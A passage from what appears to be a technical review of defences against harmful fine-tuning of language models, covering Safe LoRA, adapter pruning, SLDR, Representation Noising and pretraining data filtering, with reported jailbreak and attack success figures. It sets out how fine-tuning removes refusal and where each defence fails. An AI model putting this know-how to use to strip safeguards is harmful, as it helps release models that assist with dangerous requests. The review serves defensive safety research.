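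Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, apply the same principle to directions in the residual stream. They start from the observation that aligned models have several refusal directions, yet removing one can be enough to stop refusal. Their method finds a direction that controls refusal, removes it from every hidden state and trains the model to refuse without it. It then finds the next direction and removes both, and so on. With the columns of Q as perpendicular unit vectors that span all the directions found so far, the hidden state h becomes

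h′ = h − QQᵀh

Across six kinds of jailbreak, an average of 1.6% of attempts succeeded against the trained models. The models still answered an average of 88.5% of harmless prompts, more than models with other defences of similar strength did.

These methods make refusal more redundant while the weights stay fixed. The attacks in both studies changed the prompt or switched neurons off, but further harmful training can instead change any weight that remains trainable. NeuronGuard's formal guarantee assumes that an attacker disturbs only neurons that are clearly more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones. Training the last layer alone removed explicit refusal in four of Lee and colleagues' six models, so many redundant signals in earlier layers might fail together at the output.

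In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) place safety in neurons that later training on other tasks doesn't change. Like freezing, this should help most when the new data have nothing to do with refusal. No one has yet tested whether redundancy or careful placement raises the number of harmful examples a model can withstand. Repeating the experiments with 5 to 100 examples on models trained in these ways would test this.

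## Projecting, replacing and restoring weights

A developer who can't prevent fine-tuning from weakening refusal can try to repair the weights afterwards. Removing the strongest singular directions of the fine-tuning update sometimes works, but this method doesn't use the weight changes from safety training. If safety training occupies its own part of weight space, a developer could keep the parts of later updates that fit it and discard the rest.

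### Safe LoRA

*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a repair for models fine-tuned with LoRA. It needs no data and no further training, only the weights of an aligned and an unaligned version of the model. For each adapted matrix, the difference between them is the alignment matrix:

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

The unaligned version is normally the base model, so V contains everything that post-training changed, not just safety. The standard projection onto the output directions of V is

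P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

The adapter adds an update D, and PD is the part of D that lies in those directions. Safe LoRA replaces D with PD if the cosine similarity between the two is below a threshold. Otherwise, it leaves D unchanged.

If V has a single column, (0.3, 0.4), P keeps only the part of an update that lies along the unit vector (0.6, 0.8). The table shows the rule applied with a threshold of 0.35.

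| Update D | Projection PD | Cosine similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | Unchanged |
| (1, 0) | (0.36, 0.48) | 0.6 | Unchanged |
| (1, −0.5) | (0.12, 0.16) | 0.18 | Replaced by (0.12, 0.16) |
| (−0.3, −0.4) | (−0.3, −0.4) | 1 | Unchanged |

The last row is a problem for the method because the update is exactly −V, and adding it to the aligned weights restores the unaligned ones. The rule leaves this update unchanged because a projection keeps everything along a line, in both directions.

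Real alignment matrices have thousands of columns. If V is square and has full rank, its columns span every output direction, so P returns every update unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the DPO updates they measured were close to full rank. Yet Hsu and colleagues report that the exact formula worked well, so either V had a lower rank in their model or numerical error affected the inversion.

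For most of their tests they used a faster approximation:

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

This is not a true projection, because doubling V doubles C. In the example, V has length 0.5, so C is half of P and the third update shrinks to (0.06, 0.08). For a full matrix, C multiplies the part of an update along each output direction of V by that direction's squared singular value divided by ‖V‖. The largest of these factors equals ‖V‖ divided by the stable rank of V. If V had length 4 and stable rank 40, C would shrink every part of the update by at least 90%. The method may therefore work largely by removing most of the update. This would explain why Lee and colleagues did equally well by just shrinking the update when they tested a similar projection.

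#### Reported results

Hsu and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-Chat with rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices. GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of answers from 1 (safest) to 5. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained no refusal phrase.

| Fine-tuning data | Harm score: LoRA | Safe LoRA | Attack success: LoRA | Safe LoRA | Usefulness: LoRA | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
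| 100 harmful examples | 4.66 | 1.06 | 95.8% | 3.0% | 4.54 | 6.34 |
| 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 2.63 | 1.30 | 45.5% | 8.8% | 50.7% | 49.8% |
| About 50,000 ordinary instructions | 2.25 | 1.09 | 86.7% | 6.7% | 5.06 | 5.62 |

In the first and third rows, usefulness is a score out of 10 for general conversation, and in the second row it is word overlap with reference summaries. Before fine-tuning, the model had a harm score of 1.06, an attack success rate of 3.0%, a conversation score of 6.31 and a summary score of 34%.

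In the first row, the repaired model is almost identical to the original on every measure. Hsu and colleagues projected all the adapted matrices in this test, and deleting the adapter would have given the same result. The second row is more informative, because the threshold selected only 7 matrices (about 11%) and the model still kept nearly all its new summarising skill.

The method worked less well on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where it had to project about 35% of the matrices to cut attack success from 20.6% to 10.3%. Mixing some safe examples into the training data resulted in a slightly lower attack success rate of 8.5%. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows the method may be able to get around it.

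#### Pruning adapters by distance

*Safe Pruning LoRA* (Ao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) removes the suspect adapters, which returns those matrices to their aligned weights. It computes the distance ‖D − PD‖ for each adapted matrix, subtracts the average distance, rescales the result by the spread of the distances, and removes the ten adapters with the highest scores. Since the average and the scale are the same for every matrix in a model, ranking by plain distance would give the same order. Unlike cosine similarity, distance grows with the size of an update, so pruning tends to target large updates.

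In a similar test with dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples, pruning cut attack success in Llama-2-7B-Chat from 25.3% to 6.9%, compared with 8.6% for Safe LoRA, and the summaries were slightly better too. In Gemma-7B, attack success fell from 70.5% to 25.6%, compared with 33.6% for Safe LoRA.

These results give little evidence of where the damage was. Selecting by distance picked adapters throughout the network, while Safe LoRA's cosine rule picked mostly the first and last layers, and both worked. When Ao and colleagues projected their ten selected adapters instead of removing them, attack success in Llama-2 was 6.7%, almost the same as with removal, so the part that projection preserves made little difference. They did not report removing ten random adapters, which would show whether the choice of adapters mattered.

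There are also two reasons to be cautious about these results. Removing 20 adapters gave a higher attack success rate (8.6%) than removing ten, although removing more adapters should bring the model closer to the original, which scored 5.2%. In another test, the reported harm score is 0.79, which is below the scale's minimum of 1.

### Testing whether alignment directions are specific to safety

Safe LoRA assumes that the directions of V have a special connection with safety. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this on Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and three sizes of Qwen2.5. They decomposed the aligned-minus-base difference and took its strongest k output directions, the columns of U_k. The projection

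P_k = U_k U_kᵀ

keeps the part of a later update that lies in these directions. Choosing a limited k avoids the problem of a full-rank V.

They then fine-tuned each aligned model separately on 20,000 maths problems and on 4,000 harmful answers. If the directions are specific to safety, they should capture much of the update from the harmful answers and little of the update from the maths problems. As a control, they projected the same updates onto the same number of random directions.

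The table shows results with a quarter of the directions. Maths is accuracy on school-level problems, and harm is a score from 1 to 5 given by a model.

| Model | Maths: aligned | Full update | Strongest quarter | Random quarter | Harm: aligned | Full update | Strongest quarter | Random quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 2.80 | 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.05 |
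| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 1.55 | 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.65 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 1.47 | 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.30 | 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.40 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.74 | 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |

The strongest directions contained no more of either update's squared size than random directions did, but the part of the update in them usually affected behaviour more. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that training along these directions changes behaviour strongly, whatever the model is being taught.

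This fits the two smallest models best. In the 7-billion-parameter models, the strongest directions had a clear advantage over random ones for harm but almost none for maths. In Llama 2, they carried 36% of the rise in harm, compared with 10% for random directions, and 40% of the gain in maths, compared with 30%. The differences in maths scores are only about one percentage point and could be noise, but the strongest directions could still have some connection to safety in these two models.

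A second experiment tested whether a developer can filter the harm out. The researchers trained the models on a mixture of maths and harmful answers, with 20% harmful, and removed the alignment directions from the update. Maths accuracy fell faster than it did when they removed random directions, while harm fell at about the same rate. Filtering out these directions thus had no advantage as a repair. (It is also the reverse of Safe LoRA, which keeps the alignment directions and discards the others.)

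#### Overlap between updates

Safety might still occupy some other set of directions. To look for one, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the strongest directions of whole weight updates, using an overlap score that is 0 when two sets are at right angles and 1 when one contains the other. Alignment and harmful training change safety in opposite ways, so if there were a shared safety region, their updates should overlap most. This pair did not have the highest overlap in any layer of any model. In the results the researchers highlight, the maths and harmful updates overlapped most.

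The starting point may explain part of this, because the maths and harmful runs began from the same aligned checkpoint, whereas the alignment update began from the base model. Zhu and colleagues similarly found that reinforcement-learning runs that start from the same model change many of the same weights even when their data differ.

The researchers also replaced general alignment with training on safe answers alone, and the conclusions held. But this training lowered Llama 2's harm score only from 4.27 to 3.54, while Meta's chat version scored 1.74, so the safety update was too weak to be a good test for a safety subspace. Results were also similar for a small Llama model trained with DPO, and for projections applied to one layer at a time in the smallest Qwen model.

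#### Overlap between activations

To compare activations, Ponkshe and colleagues collected hidden states from 5,000 maths problems, 5,000 harmful questions and 5,000 toxic statements. The hidden states from the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those from the maths problems.

This is consistent with the many probes that separate harmful from harmless requests. Suppose harmless prompts produce states (1, x) and harmful ones (3, x), with x varying widely in both groups. Both groups span the same plane, so their spans overlap completely, but a cut-off of 2 on the first number separates the groups perfectly. The experiment is evidence against a subspace that only harmful prompts use, but it is not evidence that probes can't detect harm. Ponkshe and colleagues also accept that a single direction can control refusal in a given model.

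### Retraining two layers and routing requests to them

If projection can't reliably separate safety from other learning, a developer can instead train the model to refuse again. In *SLDR* (selective layers recovery and dynamic routing), Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) retrain just two layers and switch the repair on only for requests that look harmful.

They choose the layers before any fine-tuning, using the test in which Li, Li and colleagues scaled one layer at a time and counted refusals of harmless requests. The score is again the difference in refusals divided by the size of the scaling, but here its sign matters. A positive score means strengthening the layer increases refusals, and a negative score means it reduces them.

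In Llama 3.1 8B, the five layers with the largest effects were 13 (+200), 12 (−185), 10 (+180), 8 (−170) and 15 (+135). Neighbouring layers can have opposite effects. In layer 12, strengthening the weights by 20% gave 37 fewer refusals than weakening them by 20%. A map of "safety layers" that ignores sign would hide this, and so would scaling a block that contains layers with positive and negative effects.

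The counts are rough, though, because the test treats an answer as a refusal if it contains any of a few phrases, such as "cannot", "it is not" and "it's important to". Helpful answers use these phrases too, so a layer could score highly by making the model sound more cautious.

#### Recovery

After a customer has fine-tuned the model, Zhang and colleagues train an adapter on the layers with the highest and lowest scores, using 100 harmful requests paired with safe answers. A router compares the hidden state of each request with stored harmful and harmless examples. If the state is closer on average to the harmful ones, the router switches the adapter on. Otherwise, the customer's model handles the request without the adapter.

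The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 to judge the sentiment of film reviews, on data containing up to 20% harmful examples. SLDR cut the average share of unsafe answers from 11.5% to 0.08%, and accuracy on the reviews stayed at about 92%. When all 1,000 training examples were harmful, SLDR cut the share from 36.7% to 0.2%. In Mistral, with 10% harmful data, it cut the share from 49.4% to 0.1%.

But the choice of layers contributed little to this. The table shows the share of unsafe answers after recovery training in different places.

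| Layers trained | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 3.2% | 49.4% |
| Lowest score only | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Highest score only | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| All other layers | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Highest and lowest | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Zhang and colleagues say selecting both layers is essential, but in Mistral every option removed nearly all unsafe answers, and in Qwen the highest-scoring layer alone did as well as the pair. The signed scores may reflect a real feature of these models, but successful recovery doesn't confirm that refusal was damaged in the selected layers.

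The router matters more for preserving the customer's task. Accuracy at classifying news articles was 84.3% with routing and 72.7% with the adapter always on. In its own test, the router separated harmful requests from news articles perfectly, but these are easy to tell apart, and it is less clear how it would treat harmless questions about dangerous subjects. SLDR also gave little protection against one kind of disguised request, reducing the share of unsafe answers from 66.8% without a defence to 61.5%.

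The defence also depends on the provider running the model. Anyone who has the weights can leave the adapter off.

### Defences for released weights

Developers can't repair a model's weights after an attack once they have released them, so the model itself has to be hard to retrain. Ordinary safety training doesn't make it hard to retrain, because it mostly leaves the underlying capabilities in place, as in the "wrapper" experiments with counting.

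#### Representation Noising

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, tried to remove the information that harmful training would build on. Their method continues to train an aligned model with the loss

L = L_harmless + α L_noise − β L_harmful

The first term preserves ordinary abilities. L_noise measures how far the hidden states for harmful text are from random noise, and training reduces it layer by layer. L_harmful is the usual prediction loss on harmful answers, and the minus sign makes training increase it.

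The researchers then fine-tuned the defended Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful answers. A classifier scored the harmfulness of the model's new answers from 0 to 1, with 1 the most harmful.

| Defence | Before attack | Weakest attack: 1,000 examples | Strongest attack: 10,000 examples, higher learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| More refusal training | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Raised loss on harmful answers, no noise | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
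| Representation Noising | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Additional training on 10,000 refusals gave no protection. Representation Noising withstood all six attacks in this series, and MMLU accuracy fell only from 46% to 45%.

To find out where the defence acts, Rosati and colleagues applied it with some layers frozen. After an attack with 10,000 examples at the lowest learning rate, the harm score was 0.13 with layers 20 to 31 frozen, 0.55 with layers 10 to 20 frozen and 0.73 with layers 0 to 10 frozen. The last score was no better than with no defence. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from this that removing harmful information has to begin in the lower layers.

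Freezing only the last layer gave a score of 0.67, which doesn't fit the result for layers 20 to 31, since that block includes the last layer. This may be variation between runs. The results for the early layers are much more consistent, since freezing them destroyed the defence in all three attacks tested. A defence that only raised the loss on harmful answers mainly changed the late layers, and it failed against the stronger attacks.

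Probes separated harmful from harmless text less accurately in the defended model than in the original, and harmful fine-tuning did not restore their accuracy. This supports the claim that some information was removed, but accuracy stayed above chance, so the removal was incomplete.

The protection is also narrow. Rosati and colleagues report that higher learning rates and more data can defeat it, as can harmful questions from a different dataset. A defence trained on harmful questions did not protect against toxic text. Harmless training could also weaken the defence. After the model had learned one text-generation task, the weakest attack raised its harm score to 0.27.

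Defences of this kind have done poorly in later re-tests. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reviewed work on making models resistant to tampering, including Representation Noising, in *Deep Ignorance* and concluded that fine-tuning can consistently undo the existing techniques within several hundred steps.

#### Models that never learned the material

O'Brien and colleagues instead filtered out documents about biology that could be misused before pretraining. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter discarded any document with at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the main pretraining documents. A looser version used a classifier to restore some of the documents discarded from the last stage of pretraining. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

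The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered model on questions about the filtered subject, and the researchers found no loss in other abilities. They then trained the models on 305 million tokens of the missing material, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training over ten times longer than models with the best post-training defences.

The comparison with circuit breakers is the most relevant to safety fine-tuning. Circuit breakers at first suppressed the same knowledge about as well as filtering did. But fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to the subject quickly restored the knowledge in the models with circuit breakers, and not in the filtered models. Circuit-breaker training had hidden knowledge that the weights still held, while the filtered models had little to recover.

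Filtering has a different weakness. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breakers reduced this effect, but no combination of defences withstood further training combined with passages in the prompt.

Filtering pretraining data is not a substitute for refusal training either. O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge in models without chat training, so their experiment doesn't show that refusals would last any longer in a filtered model. Filtering suits harms that depend on specialised facts, but writing an insult or a threat takes only common knowledge, which a developer could hardly remove from the pretraining data.
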